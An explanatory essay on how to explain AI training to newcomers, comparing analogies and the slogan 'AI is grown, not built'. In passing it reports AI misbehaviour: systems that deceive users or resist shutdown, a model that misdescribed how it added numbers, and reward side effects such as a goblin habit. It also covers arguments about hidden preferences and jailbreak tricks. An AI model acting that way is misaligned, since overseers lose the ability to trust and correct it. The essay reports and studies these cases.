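Experiments on teaching suggest that the order of definitions and cases matters. In *A Time for Telling* (1998), Schwartz and Bransford taught three groups of university students about research on memory. The first group studied simplified data from several experiments side by side, looked for the patterns that distinguished them, and then heard a lecture. The second summarised a textbook chapter about the same experiments and then heard the same lecture. The third analysed the data twice and heard no lecture. When the students later predicted the results of an experiment they had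 not seen, the first group did clearly better than the other two.

The third group shows that the cases were not enough by themselves and that the students needed someone to tell them the principle. But they could make more use of it after they had noticed the differences it explains, so a definition at the start of a lesson comes too early.

Examples also help when they come after the definition. In *The Power of Examples*, Rawson, Thomas and Jacoby (2015) had students study definitions of psychology concepts. Some students then read examples of each concept, while others reread the definitions. Those who had read examples were better at identifying which concept a new situation illustrated, and the difference was large by the usual standards of research on learning. Rereading gave the other students extra practice with the wording, but recognising a concept in an unfamiliar case is a different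 skill. A person needs that skill when a chatbot cites a court case that doesn't exist.

None of these four works involved teaching people about AI. Two are about how students learn psychology, Chi's is about processes in the natural sciences, and Rozenblit and Keil mostly asked people about household devices and similar things. It is reasonable to infer that the same difficulties affect explanations of learned systems, since training is a hidden process that people learn about through a short verbal definition, but this inference needs testing with lessons on AI itself.

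### What definitions are good for

A lawyer could fairly object that Article 3(1) was never meant to teach beginners. Regulators need a boundary that companies and courts can apply, and they have reasons not to draw it between designed and learned systems. A program that wrongly denies someone a loan does the same harm whether people wrote its rules or it learned them in training.

The breadth of Mitchell's definition also helps in research. Its three terms (experience, task and performance measure) apply to both a checkers program and a self-driving car, and an engineer who uses them must state what counts as success before claiming that a system has learned anything. Examiners need wording that they can mark consistently. The terms "base optimizer" and "mesa-optimizer" help specialists distinguish what training rewards from what the trained system pursues, which everyday language tends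 to conflate.

Definitions can help beginners too, once they have some cases to apply them to. A student who has worked through the help-desk table and the spam filter can read Mitchell's sentence and see that it fits both. The student can also explain how the two differ when a new message arrives. The filter uses its existing weights to score an email that nobody has sent before, while the table can't answer a new question until a member of staff types in an answer.

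## Which analogies do explainers use, and where does each mislead?

An explainer who has no time to work through the example of a spam filter can use an analogy, which describes something unfamiliar (the target) in terms of something the listener knows (the source). According to the psychologist Dedre Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983), people carry over the relations between things in the source and leave behind the features of the things themselves.

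Gentner's main example is "the atom is like the solar system". The listener pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons, then infers that electrons revolve around the nucleus as planets revolve around the sun. Nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow like the sun. Some relations don't carry over either. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but only the difference in mass is mapped to the atom. Gentner argues that this is because mass belongs to a connected system, in which the sun would revolve around the planet if the planet were heavier. Heat doesn't affect the orbit. She calls this preference for connected relations the systematicity principle. Her later overview in *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) reports general agreement that people map structure in this way.

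A physicist can check which relations hold in an atom, but someone who has only just heard of atoms cannot, and newcomers to AI are equally unable to check which relations hold in a chatbot. If they hear that a chatbot is like a brain, then by Gentner's principle they are likely to carry over the best-connected system they know about brains, in which beliefs, wishes and feelings cause each other and cause behaviour. She did not test this case, but it shows how a listener can interpret an analogy in the normal way and still reach a wrong conclusion.

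### How a useful analogy leaves an error behind

Medical teachers often compare blood vessels to household plumbing. The comparison works well for resistance, which depends mainly on the vessel's width. But vessels also stretch, and the heart pumps in beats, which adds other kinds of opposition to the flow. *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues, 1988) reports that medical students often ignored these other kinds or explained them as resistance. Some thought that stretchiness mattered only because it lets a vessel change its width.

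The students knew that blood vessels aren't rigid, but they still made these mistakes about things that follow from rigidity in a pipe. A teacher who warned them that vessels aren't really pipes would have corrected a belief they didn't hold. An explainer who adds "of course, it isn't really a brain" may be doing the same. Spiro and colleagues report that the errors appeared even when teachers and textbooks stressed an analogy's limits, and that what students kept over time was the core of the analogy.

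Their evidence is limited because the examples came from open-ended discussions that mostly had other purposes, and the report gives no counts. It also concerns students who needed an advanced understanding, and they accept that a simple analogy can serve beginners who will go no further. Gray and Holyoak (2021) are more accepting of flawed analogies in the classroom. They say that comparing a cell to a restaurant kitchen fails in obvious ways, since kitchens do not reproduce by splitting in two, but can still be valuable if the instructor recognises the shortcomings.

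Most people who ask how a chatbot differs from a payroll program are beginners who won't study the subject further. An imperfect analogy will probably do them little harm unless it leads them to misunderstand one of the three claims (about training, hidden reasons and human choice). Leaving aside the comparison with growing a plant, five analogies are common enough to need checking against those claims.

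### The brain

Artificial neural networks take their name from the brain, so the comparison is built into the term. Neurons correspond to the model's units, the connections between neurons to its weights, and learning from experience to training. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *What is artificial intelligence?* makes the comparison cautiously, repeating a definition of deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, as "loosely based on the information-processing architecture of the brain".

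Other writers leave out the word "loosely". The legal scholar Tomas Fitzgerald reviewed all uses of the term "neural network" in a set of Australian law journals from 2015 to 2021, and described the results in The Conversation in 2022. He found nearly 50 papers that used the term, and most tried to explain it. Two-thirds of the explanations referred to the mind or to biological neurons, and the overwhelming majority of those suggested that AI systems replicate how human minds or brains work. Only three papers engaged with the mathematics beyond a broad mention of statistics. Two used a visual aid, and none showed a formula or code.

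Fitzgerald's review covers what law academics wrote before ChatGPT, and cannot show what their readers came to believe. But he also describes a case in which a Federal Court of Australia judge allowed a patent application to name an AI system as the inventor, partly because a comparison with human neurons led him to conclude that the system could count as autonomous. The Full Federal Court later overturned his decision.

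Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) explains where comparing artificial networks to brains misleads. Artificial networks descend from a 1943 model that treated each neuron as a switch that is either on or off. Living neurons also vary the strength, pattern and frequency of their signals, and they communicate through many different chemicals. Even a maggot has a neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that only signals how far the body has stretched. An artificial network needs five to eight layers of units to match the complexity of a single biological neuron. Backpropagation, the method used to calculate how each weight in a deep network should change, did not come directly from neuroscience.

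Artificial neural networks do resemble the brain in some ways. Rosenblatt's perceptron, the ancestor of the two-weight spam filter, took from neuroscience the idea that a system can learn by adjusting its connections. Image-recognition networks work from edges up to larger shapes, much as the visual system does. The MIT neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko and her team found that artificial networks and the human brain can process sentences in a similar way. So the comparison is useful to researchers, who know which parts of it to ignore.

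The brain analogy is best at showing newcomers how hard a trained system is to understand. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, used it this way on the television programme *60 Minutes*, saying that once a network gets really complicated, people know no more about what is going on in it than about what is going on in a brain (CBS News, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks*, 2023). The analogy only partly conveys the role of training, since people are born with brains and consider some abilities innate. It leaves out human choice altogether, because nobody selects a brain's data or objective. Listeners may infer that an AI system has a mind and acts for itself, which is close to the step the Australian judge took.

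### The pupil or child

The pupil analogy is convenient because it covers both programmed and trained systems. Quanta Magazine describes the years when computer scientists concentrated on writing detailed instructions with the line "Programming meant helicopter parenting". The programmed system is a child whose parents dictate every move, and the trained system is a child who practises and is corrected.

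*How we teach AI models* uses the analogy of a basketball player who plays 10,000 games and improves faster with a coach. The post acknowledges that "Models don't learn exactly like humans, but human learning provides a useful analogy." It compares the first stage of training to studying an enormous library of other people's experience. The coach best fits post-training, in which people or programs score a model's responses.

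The school analogy shows that people make choices about an AI system, just as a school chooses the books and sets the exam, and an employer decides what job the graduate will do. But many lessons consist of a teacher stating a rule and pupils applying it, which is much closer to programming. Listeners who remember lessons like these may not grasp that the system's behaviour came from training.

Comparing a trained AI system to a pupil is least reliable when it suggests that the system can explain how it reached an answer. A teacher can ask a pupil to show their working. But when Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added two numbers, it described the method taught in schools, which it had not used.

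Listeners may also infer that a model learns as quickly as a child and with the same understanding. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about 500 billion words, 5,000 times the roughly 100 million that a typical child encounters by age 10, according to Understanding AI's *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2023), by the journalist Timothy Lee and the cognitive scientist Sean Trott. A pupil can remember a correction the next day, but the corrections that CNTI's interviewees gave their chatbots did not retrain the model.

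### The trained dog

Many accounts use dog training to explain reinforcement learning, in which a system receives scores for what it does instead of correct answers to copy. A writer in Scientific American describes teaching a dog to sit with praise and treats, and concludes that designers can treat an AI system "like we treat animals we are training". A machine learning researcher explains in Fast Company Middle East that the field borrowed the idea of rewarding desirable behaviour from animal psychology, and the Harvard Gazette traces it to B. F. Skinner's experiments on shaping behaviour with rewards and punishments.

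In the dog-training analogy, the trick stands for the behaviour the developer wants, the treat for a high score, and the dog's stronger habit for the changed weights. The trainer doesn't write instructions inside the dog, but is clearly responsible for what it has been taught to do.

The dog-training analogy also helps explain side effects. Suppose a dog happens to tilt its head when it sits, and the trainer likes this and gives treats more quickly. Soon the dog tilts its head at everyone. OpenAI's models picked up a habit of mentioning goblins in much the same way, because a reward for a nerdy style also favoured mentions of the creatures. To find out why a dog behaves as it does, the trainer has to experiment, perhaps by saying "sit" without the usual hand signal. The analogy therefore partly conveys how hard it is to tell why a trained system does what it does, but dog owners tend to be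 confident that they know what their dogs are thinking, which weakens the point.

The dog analogy fits the earlier stage of training poorly, however. A dog can already see, run and feel hungry before its first lesson, whereas an untrained language model starts with random numbers and produces gibberish. The dog therefore corresponds to a base model, which has already trained on a vast amount of text. An explanation that mentions only treats leaves out where most of a chatbot's abilities came from.

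The treat is the most misleading part of the dog-training analogy, because a dog sits in order to get it. In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that the training program uses to determine how to change the model's weights. The model does not have to want the number, or even receive it as an input. Someone who takes the treat literally may think that chatbots crave approval, or that scolding one will teach it. Some writers on AI safety try to avoid this by imagining a breeder who keeps only the dogs that sit and never gives them treats. This version removes the craving, but it describes selection among many animals rather than training. Researchers debate whether training can give a model something that works like a goal, and the use of the word "reward" does not settle that question.

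The Scientific American writer sensibly cautions that a dog can sit on command without understanding concepts such as "love" or "good". This may discourage people from imagining that a chatbot has a humanlike mind, though the point is harder to remember when the chatbot can discuss both words at length.

### Evolution

Later in the *60 Minutes* interview, the presenter Scott Pelley asked Hinton why we don't know exactly how AI works if it was designed by people. "No, it wasn't," Hinton replied. He said people had designed the learning algorithm, which was "a bit like designing the principle of evolution." When that algorithm interacts with data, he said, it produces complicated networks that do things well, but nobody really understands how.

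In Hinton's comparison, the learning algorithm corresponds to the principle of evolution, the data to the environment, and the trained network to an organism. The comparison answers Pelley's question. Nobody designed the eye, and biologists had to investigate how eyes work even though they could take one apart. From this, listeners can accept that useful behaviour doesn't need a designer, which is the idea people find hardest to reach on their own when they think about chatbots.

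Hinton also included people, as the designers of the principle. Shorter versions, such as "AI evolved", leave them out. Natural selection has no developer who picks the environment or decides what counts as success, so a listener may conclude that no one is accountable for the result.

Training also differs from evolution in its mechanism. Evolution works through random variation in a population, where some individuals leave more offspring than others. Gradient descent usually adjusts a single model rather than selecting among many, and it calculates which way to move each weight. People who miss this difference may infer that an AI system has a survival instinct, because animals acquired theirs through evolution. A trained system might behave as if it had one, but showing this would take separate evidence.

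### Can evolution predict what AI will do?

Some writers use the comparison to make predictions, which requires evolution and training to match much more closely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that human history shows what to expect from training. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, which left humans with a taste for sweetness. Humans later invented sweeteners with no calories. They also invented contraception, which works against the reproduction that selection had favoured. By analogy, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that training a powerful system to be helpful will give it strange preferences of its own, which lead to helpful behaviour only under the conditions of training.

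Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, criticized an earlier version of this reasoning in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). (The "sharp left turn" is Soares's term for a point at which a system's abilities leap ahead while the methods that kept it well behaved stop working.) Pope argues that training an AI system resembles the learning a person does within a lifetime far more than it resembles the selection of genes. Selection acted on genes, which build a brain that then learns throughout a person's life. No individual learned what to eat on the savannah and then moved to a world with supermarkets. Modern people who love ice cream learned to love it by eating it.

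Pope also explains the sudden rise in human abilities differently. For most of prehistory, much of what a person learned was lost when they died. Once people could pass on their knowledge through culture, it accumulated quickly. AI developers do not start with a comparable bottleneck, so he sees no reason to expect the same kind of leap.

Nora Belrose and Pope add another difference in *AI is easy to control* (2023). Evolution could influence people's values only indirectly, through genes, whereas developers can inspect and change every weight in a model. But developers seldom know what a given weight does, so this access gives them less control than it may seem to. Gradient descent can adjust the weights without anyone understanding them, but it can only improve a model's score on the chosen reward or penalty. If that measure is slightly wrong, access to the weights won't by itself reveal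 the mistake.

Pope's point about genes and lifetimes is more damaging, because it shows that the evolutionary analogy's predictions change with the choice of what to compare. That makes the analogy of little use for forecasting. It still supports the weaker claim that rewarding one thing can produce another, but OpenAI's goblins demonstrate this without biology. In that case developers also found the cause and removed it, as Belrose and Pope would expect, though a fondness for goblins is much easier to notice than a hidden preference would be. Explainers can use evolution to show how behaviour can arise without anyone designing it, as Hinton did, and still leave open what preferences future systems will have.

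### Knobs turned until the output improves

Lee and Trott ask the reader to imagine an unfamiliar shower. The bather points the knob in a random direction, feels the water, and turns the knob one way if the water is too hot and the other if it is too cold. The turns get smaller as the water nears the right temperature.

This is gradient descent with one weight. Suppose the ideal temperature is 38°C, each unit on the knob changes the water by one degree, and the penalty is the square of the error. At 46°C the error is 8 and the penalty is 64. The slope of the penalty is twice the error, or 16. Turning the knob down by a quarter of the slope lowers the temperature by 4 degrees, to 42°C. The same rule then brings it to 40°C and 39°C. The steps shrink automatically because the slope does.

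Lee and Trott extend the shower analogy to a language model by adding 50,257 taps, one for each word the model can produce. The goal is for water to come out only of the tap for the next word in the text. Behind the taps is a maze of pipes with valves, which correspond to the weights. Someone runs the water to see which tap it comes from, then shuts it off. An army of "intelligent squirrels" then traces the pipes backwards, tightening and loosening valves, which corresponds to backpropagation. One pipe may feed many taps, so an adjustment that helps with one word can spoil another. Lee and Trott admit that the picture gets silly if taken too literally, since GPT-3 would need 175 billion valves.

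Even so, the valve analogy is the most literal of the five. Making Science Public's *Sandboxes and moats* (2026) argues that AI metaphors, unlike those of genetics, have no more literal explanation behind them. That seems right about what billions of weights do together, which nobody can yet describe in plain terms, but it is too pessimistic about training. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts numbers to reduce an error, so a listener who understands the valves only has to replace "valve" with "number".

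The analogy misleads because knobs are familiar. A person turns a shower knob by hand, and it has one known effect. A listener may conclude that engineers set each weight themselves, or that OpenAI could have found the goblin valve and closed it. Both ideas lead back to the belief that programmers wrote the behaviour. The squirrels can also mislead, because they are clever creatures acting on purpose, while the real work is a calculation. The maze of shared pipes better shows why the weights are hard to interpret, so an explainer who shortens the analogy to "turning knobs" cuts its most useful part. The larger version also obscures human choice. In the single shower, someone wants a certain temperature, but in the larger version the text determines the right tap, and nobody mentions who chose the text.

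### Pairing analogies whose errors differ

The table rates each analogy on the three claims. The ratings follow from the comparisons above and not from tests on listeners.

| Analogy | Behaviour came from training | Nobody can simply read off why | People chose data, objective and use | Likely false inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | Partly | Yes | No | It has a mind and acts for itself |
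| Pupil | Partly | Partly | Yes | It understands and remembers corrections as a child does |
| Dog | Yes, for post-training | Partly | Yes | It wants the reward |
| Evolution | Yes | Yes | Only in Hinton's version | It has a drive to survive |
| Knobs | Yes | Partly | Partly | An engineer set each number and knows its effect |

Since warnings alone did not protect the medical students, Spiro and colleagues recommend adding a second analogy that is right where the first is wrong. Their main example is muscle. Teachers compare the tiny arms that pull inside a muscle fibre to a rowing crew. This describes the arms well but the movement poorly, because oars slip through water while the arms grip something and pull it towards the middle. A turnbuckle, a threaded fitting that draws two rods together, shows the pulling correctly but has nothing like oars, so students need to keep both analogies.

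By this reasoning, the pupil and the dog make a poor pair. Both have wants and some understanding, so hearing both gives a listener more reason to imagine a mind. Knobs and evolution work much better together. Knobs have no wants, which counters the idea of a survival instinct. Nobody labelled the parts of an organism or set them by hand, which counters the idea of an engineer who knows what every knob does. Someone who had heard only about knobs might expect OpenAI to turn down the knob for goblins, while someone who had heard only about evolution might wonder how goblins helped the model survive. Hearing both analogies makes either conclusion less likely.

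That pair of analogies still does little to explain the role of human choice. Adding the dog analogy would help, but it would also bring back the misleading idea of a treat. It is simpler to say without an analogy that people chose the training text, the scoring and how the system is used.

The case for pairing analogies rests more on argument than on experiment. Spiro and colleagues had not finished formal tests of their method for combining the pictures, though they thought it worked well in informal use. They also acknowledge that several analogies at once demand a lot of a learner. Medical students have time to learn the pictures one by one, but an explainer on television may have less than a minute, and may do better with the valves and shared pipes alone, followed by a plain sentence about who chose what.

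## Is it accurate to say that AI is "grown, not built"?

Of the comparisons used to explain learned systems, only growing a plant has become a slogan. Company founders, campaigners and citizen lobbyists all use versions of "AI is grown, not built", which is short enough for a headline. The slogan is fairly accurate about a model's weights and the procedures they encode. It is wrong about much of the software around the model, and it leaves out the people who trained the model.

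### Where the phrase came from

Amodei credits the comparison to Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies the insides of neural networks. Olah expressed the same idea differently in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He said that nobody knows how to write a program that classifies images, but people can write a neural network that creates one. He compared the result to an alien organism that lands on Earth and has biologists competing to study it. He also called a network's architecture its scaffolding.

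By November 2024, Olah was saying of neural networks that "we don't program, we don't make them, we grow them", in a conversation included in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He compares the architecture to a scaffold and the training objective to a light. Circuits, which are groups of connected units that together do a job, grow on the scaffold from a random start, towards the light. Olah calls the result an "almost biological entity" and the thing that people actually create, but a few sentences later he says "We didn't create it". That is an easy slip to make in conversation, and the slogan makes it more likely. Engineers do create a model, in the sense that it would not exist without their work, but they do not specify its inner workings.

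The short form appeared the same year in *The Compendium*, by Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour and others, who warn about advanced AI. In his April 2025 essay, Amodei makes the milder claim that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". He adds in a footnote that a gardener's control of water, sunlight, a trellis and the choice of species roughly determines where a plant grows, but not its exact shape. Later in 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares titled the second chapter of their book "Grown, Not Crafted". *Grown, Not Crafted*, the chapter's online companion, argues that AI systems violate many assumptions people usually make about human inventions.

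These people want very different things. Amodei uses the comparison to argue for more research into how models work inside, along with light-touch transparency rules and limits on chip exports. He thinks people can steer AI's progress but can't stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop it. Leahy wants to stop at least the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and he now directs the US work of ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide ban on developing it. The phrase also has a commercial use. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Eric Ho of the interpretability company Goodfire presents growing as a defect his company hopes to fix, and says he wants people to be able to "intentionally design" a network rather than just grow it from data.

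People can therefore accept the phrase without committing to a policy, though those who first hear it from a campaigner or a company may reasonably suspect that it implies one.

### Telling politicians that nobody programmed it

Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI gives the fullest account of the phrase in use. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 she briefed more than 70 UK politicians, roughly a third from the House of Commons, a third from the House of Lords, and a third from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she estimates that 80 to 85 per cent were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for small jobs such as help with a speech.

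In a comment posted on the forum LessWrong as leticiagarcia, she says that when she talked about people losing control of AI, her listeners sometimes assumed that if a system behaves in a certain way, "it must be because an engineer programmed it to do that". The Searchlight poll also found this belief that AI follows written rules. It makes loss of control hard to imagine, because an engineer who typed in a behaviour can presumably delete it. She found that the phrase "grown, not built" helped prepare listeners for the discussion.

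Her pitch follows the phrase with a short explanation of how neural networks differ from software that engineers write line by line. She advises explainers to assume no background knowledge and to replace terms such as "AGI", "machine learning", "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking" with descriptions of what they mean. She also tells them not to mention that an AI system might scheme until they have explained how such systems work.

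Much of her other advice is about making the argument easy to repeat. A politician who backs a campaign will have to explain why to constituents and colleagues, and will need a better reason than that the campaigners were nice and their pitch was compelling. A dense technical argument may persuade someone during the meeting but be forgotten soon afterwards.

García Martínez reports that one in three of the politicians she met publicly supported ControlAI's campaign statement, which acknowledges a risk of human extinction and calls for regulation of the most powerful systems. Her second account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026), covers 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026 and reports over 100 supporters. She recalls that politicians were very surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive their users or resist shutdown.

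This is an advocate's report on her own work, with no comparison group, and she does not describe any test of what the politicians understood before or after the briefings. By signing, they agreed that AI is dangerous, but they could do that without knowing how training works. The briefings also included opinion polls, press articles, and a list of eminent scientists and executives who had signed a warning, and any of these might have persuaded them. Later supporters often joined through colleagues or after emails from constituents. The politicians' surprise is good evidence that many of them held the mistaken belief, but weaker evidence that the phrase corrected it.

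Less is known about the United States. ControlAI says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, but it does not describe what they believed beforehand or understood afterwards. García Martínez quotes another advocate, who met a member of the House of Representatives in February 2025 and found that the member did not know that people can't naturally read the workings of a language model. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, looks at political effects such as a proposed amendment and emails to lawmakers, which are weak evidence of comprehension.

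### What the phrase gets across

Trott makes the best case for the comparison. Most people can't explain how a toaster oven works, he writes, but they assume that somebody can, so an invention that its own inventors don't understand sounds like a contradiction. Growing is a familiar case in which people produce something without specifying its details or fully understanding them. Dark matter is also poorly understood, but it would be a less useful comparison because people don't make it. Trott also notes that plants grow and people grow plants, so the verb leaves room for a human role.

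Unlike Olah's "we grow them", the slogan "AI is grown" doesn't mention the people who do the growing. It conveys the first of the three claims well because it directly contradicts the idea that programmers wrote the behaviour. It is much less useful for correcting the belief that a chatbot looks up stored answers, because a database also grows as people add to it.

The phrase only partly conveys the second claim, that nobody can simply read off a system's reasons. Trott's main reservation is that it leaves out what people don't understand and why. He prefers to say plainly which parts engineers understand and which they don't.

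He illustrates this with an imaginary machine made of cogs and levers. Its makers adjust it until it puffs out the right pattern of exhaust fumes for each input. To their surprise, it also learns to drive, moving forwards and backwards in sensible response to its inputs. The makers know what target they set and how they adjusted the parts, but they don't know why the machine learned to drive as well, or which cogs are responsible. The example is far less memorable than a plant, but it shows that people can build something that isn't alive and still not understand why it does what it does.

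The third claim, about human choice, is the least accurate. Olah compares the architecture to a scaffold and the objective to light, but nothing in his picture stands for the data, which may be the most important choice. A peach stone contains the plan for a peach tree, so changing the soil won't make it produce tomatoes. An untrained network contains no such plan, so Karpathy's small program, which produces first names, would produce city names if someone trained it on a list of cities. The comparison with a plant therefore understates how much people determine what a model becomes. Amodei's footnote is more accurate because it includes the choice of species among the gardener's decisions.

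The word "grown" may also strengthen the mistaken idea that a chatbot learns from every conversation, because a plant keeps growing after someone buys it.

### How a retelling turned "partly" into "not at all"

An essay by one of ControlAI's readers bears out Trott's worry about what the phrase omits. Twyman took the title of *AI Is Grown, Not Built* from García Martínez's first post, which he recommends. He understands the first claim, and finds it unsettling that the average person thinks AI is simple code that engineers can decipher. He then compares AI with the crops in his Uncle Will's backyard, which grew "impervious to rhyme or reason" and whose growth was "a magical black box". From this he concludes that "No one, not even AI masterminds, understands how generative AI works".

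Yet in the same essay Twyman repeats a quotation from García Martínez's post, in which Amodei says on a podcast that "Maybe we now like understand 3%" of how AI systems work. Twyman does not seem to notice that 3%, though very little, is more than nothing. He goes on to write of people "summoning" AI as his uncle summoned a harvest, which leaves out what researchers do understand and makes AI sound almost like magic.

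Amodei was guessing when he said 3 per cent, and he did not say in the quotation what he was counting. One possible origin is in his essay, which says that Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million concepts inside a medium-sized model and believed that even a small one might contain a billion or more. Thirty million is 3 per cent of a billion. If that is where the number came from, it measures the share of concepts that researchers had listed, not how well they understand the system.

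The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* (2026), a set of notes for American citizens who lobby politicians, includes both a careful and a careless version of the claim that AI's creators don't fully understand it. One line reads "even the creators don't fully understand how it works", but another gives lobbyists the reply "Creators understand ~3%", without Amodei's "maybe". The notes also describe ControlAI's 140 or so briefings as congressional, although they took place in the UK. García Martínez wanted arguments that people could easily repeat, but mistakes like these are also easy to repeat.

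The phrase is only partly to blame, because Twyman was also a hasty reader. He confuses the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman and Amodei signed, with a separate open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and then faults García Martínez for an error she did not make. His case alone can't show how often readers take the phrase too far. Still, nothing in "grown, not built" would have shown him that he had done so, because the phrase contains no information about what researchers know.

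Olah's own findings show that this growth follows patterns. In the Fridman interview, he describes the same features recurring in separately trained image models, including units that detect curves. Scientists have found curve detectors in monkeys too. He calls his explanation of the pattern wild speculation, but researchers can still study the pattern itself.

### Objections to the phrase

Calling AI "grown" doesn't excuse its developers, though one complaint about the phrase is that a company could use it that way. If its chatbot told a damaging lie about someone, the company could say that the behaviour just grew. But people hold growers responsible for what they sell. A farmer doesn't design a lettuce's cells, but does choose the seed, soil and pesticide, and is responsible if the lettuce makes customers ill.

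ControlAI doesn't use the phrase to excuse anyone. In her comment, García Martínez called for an independent regulator and for licences to train the largest models. But the slogan leaves out the people who train the AI, so the speaker has to mention them. Someone who heard only that ChatGPT's goblin habit "grew" would have no reason to ask who had set the reward that encouraged it. The complaint is fair when the slogan is used alone, but a second sentence about what people chose is enough to answer it.

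The phrase may also suggest that AI is alive or has a will of its own, as Olah's "organism" certainly does. Comparing AI to a plant carries less of this risk than comparing it to a child or a dog, because few people think plants have intentions. The risk rises when the speaker goes straight on to AI that deceives people or resists shutdown, as happens in a campaign briefing. García Martínez has met people who assume that a system must be conscious or evil to scheme, and she suggests clearing up that misconception beforehand. Experiments are needed to find out whether biological wording changes what people believe.

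The words "not built" are harder to defend when it comes to post-training, because developers decide in considerable detail how a chatbot should behave. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents that set out the behaviour they want, and they use post-training to push their models towards it. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Claude's training covered how to explain the limits of a relationship between a person and an AI, such as the fact that Claude did not retain anything from a conversation. Anthropic's staff wanted Claude to explain these limits and worked to get that behaviour, which sounds a lot like building.

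In this case people designed the aim but not the mechanism. If they want a model to be honest, they can't write honesty into its weights. They can only train it on examples and scores, then test the result. Training may produce something close to the aim along with something unwanted, as happened when OpenAI rewarded a nerdy style. For a commercial chatbot, Amodei's "more than" is more accurate than "not" because it allows for this mixture of design and accident.

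Interpretability research, which tries to work out how trained models do what they do, might seem to refute the phrase, because it has found parts of networks that people could have built. Olah spent years studying an image model from 2015 with about 10,000 neurons. He traced the connections of a neuron that responded to cars back to the previous layer and found strong links from neurons that detected windows, wheels and car bodies. The weights were higher for windows at the top of the car and wheels at the bottom. He calls this a simple, crude recipe for a car, and he read it straight from the weights. In the 80,000 Hours interview he says that researchers understand some parts of networks well enough to write the weights by hand, although training produced them.

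Researchers can do some of this with language models too. Amodei writes that when a model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they can follow the steps inside it from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". Anthropic's staff also made a model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations by strengthening its internal feature for the bridge. In an exercise, one team deliberately planted a fault in a model, and several other teams worked out what was wrong, some with the help of interpretability tools.

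This work refutes Twyman's version of the claim, that nobody understands anything about these systems, but it does little to weaken the original comparison. Olah said in 2021 that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. A network may also store part of its information about cars in neurons that mostly detect dogs. Engineers understand a bridge before they build it, but interpretability researchers study a model after it has been trained, and Trott adds that they generally can't be certain they have identified a circuit's function correctly. Learning how a model works this way doesn't show that anyone built it, just as botanists learn a great deal by cutting up plants that nobody built.

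### A chatbot with written parts

So far "AI" has mostly meant the model, but people rarely use a model by itself. The *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, says that analysis should often cover the whole combination of people and machines. Some parts of that combination are designed and some are learned.

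Suppose a user gets frustrated with a chatbot. It apologises, mentions that the thumbs-down button sends feedback to the company, and adds that it won't remember the conversation. Askell's interview helps explain roughly where each part of such a reply might come from. The button itself is ordinary software, but Anthropic's staff at one point wrote an instruction telling Claude to mention it to frustrated users. The remark about memory reflects post-training.

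| Part of the product | Designed or learned? | What staff can do if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down button | Designed | Find the faulty code and correct it |
| Instruction to mention the button | People wrote it, but a learned model responds to it | Reword it and test again |
| Apology and remark about memory | Learned, mostly in post-training | Train the model further, or add an instruction |
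| Filter on harmful requests | Designed if it is a list of banned words, learned if it is a second trained model | Edit the list, or retrain the filter |
| Web search | Mostly designed, though the model may choose the search terms and summarises the results | Check which page came back, then what the model made of it |

The written instruction is the part most likely to confuse a newcomer, because it looks like programming. When a line in a program displays a message, the computer displays it every time it reaches that line. An instruction to a chatbot is more text for the model to process, and what the model does with it depends on the weights. Staff can write "tell frustrated users about the button" in a few seconds, but they have to test whether the model reliably recognises frustration and responds as asked. OpenAI's instruction not to mention goblins worked in the same indirect way.

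Filters add more protection but don't make the product fully predictable. Amodei writes that there are a huge number of ways to trick a model into giving answers its developer wants to prevent, and that developers can discover them only by trial.

Web search adds to the possible causes of a chatbot's mistakes. When a chatbot without search cites a court case that does not exist, the model has made up the citation. With search, the error can also arise because a web page contains the false case, the search program returns a page about something else, or the model misreports a correct page. If the fault lies with the web page or the search program, people who think of a chatbot as a library would be about right, while "grown, not built" would lead them to look for the fault in the model.

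### A chess engine with a learned part

Many modern chess programs also combine programmed and trained parts, and here the boundary between the two is much easier to see. Programmers write code for the rules of chess and for a search procedure that looks ahead through possible moves. A trained neural network then scores each position the search reaches, giving higher scores to positions that are better for the program.

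Imagine a tiny version that looks only two moves ahead. It can play move A or move B, and its opponent has two possible replies to each.

| Program's move | Score after first reply | Score after second reply | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| B | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

Programmers wrote the search to judge each move by the opponent's reply that is worst for the program. The worst result is −0.4 for move A and +0.2 for move B, so the search picks B. Anyone can follow that reasoning, and it fully explains the choice once the scores are given. But the search code doesn't explain why the bad position after move A scores −0.4, because that score came from the network's weights.

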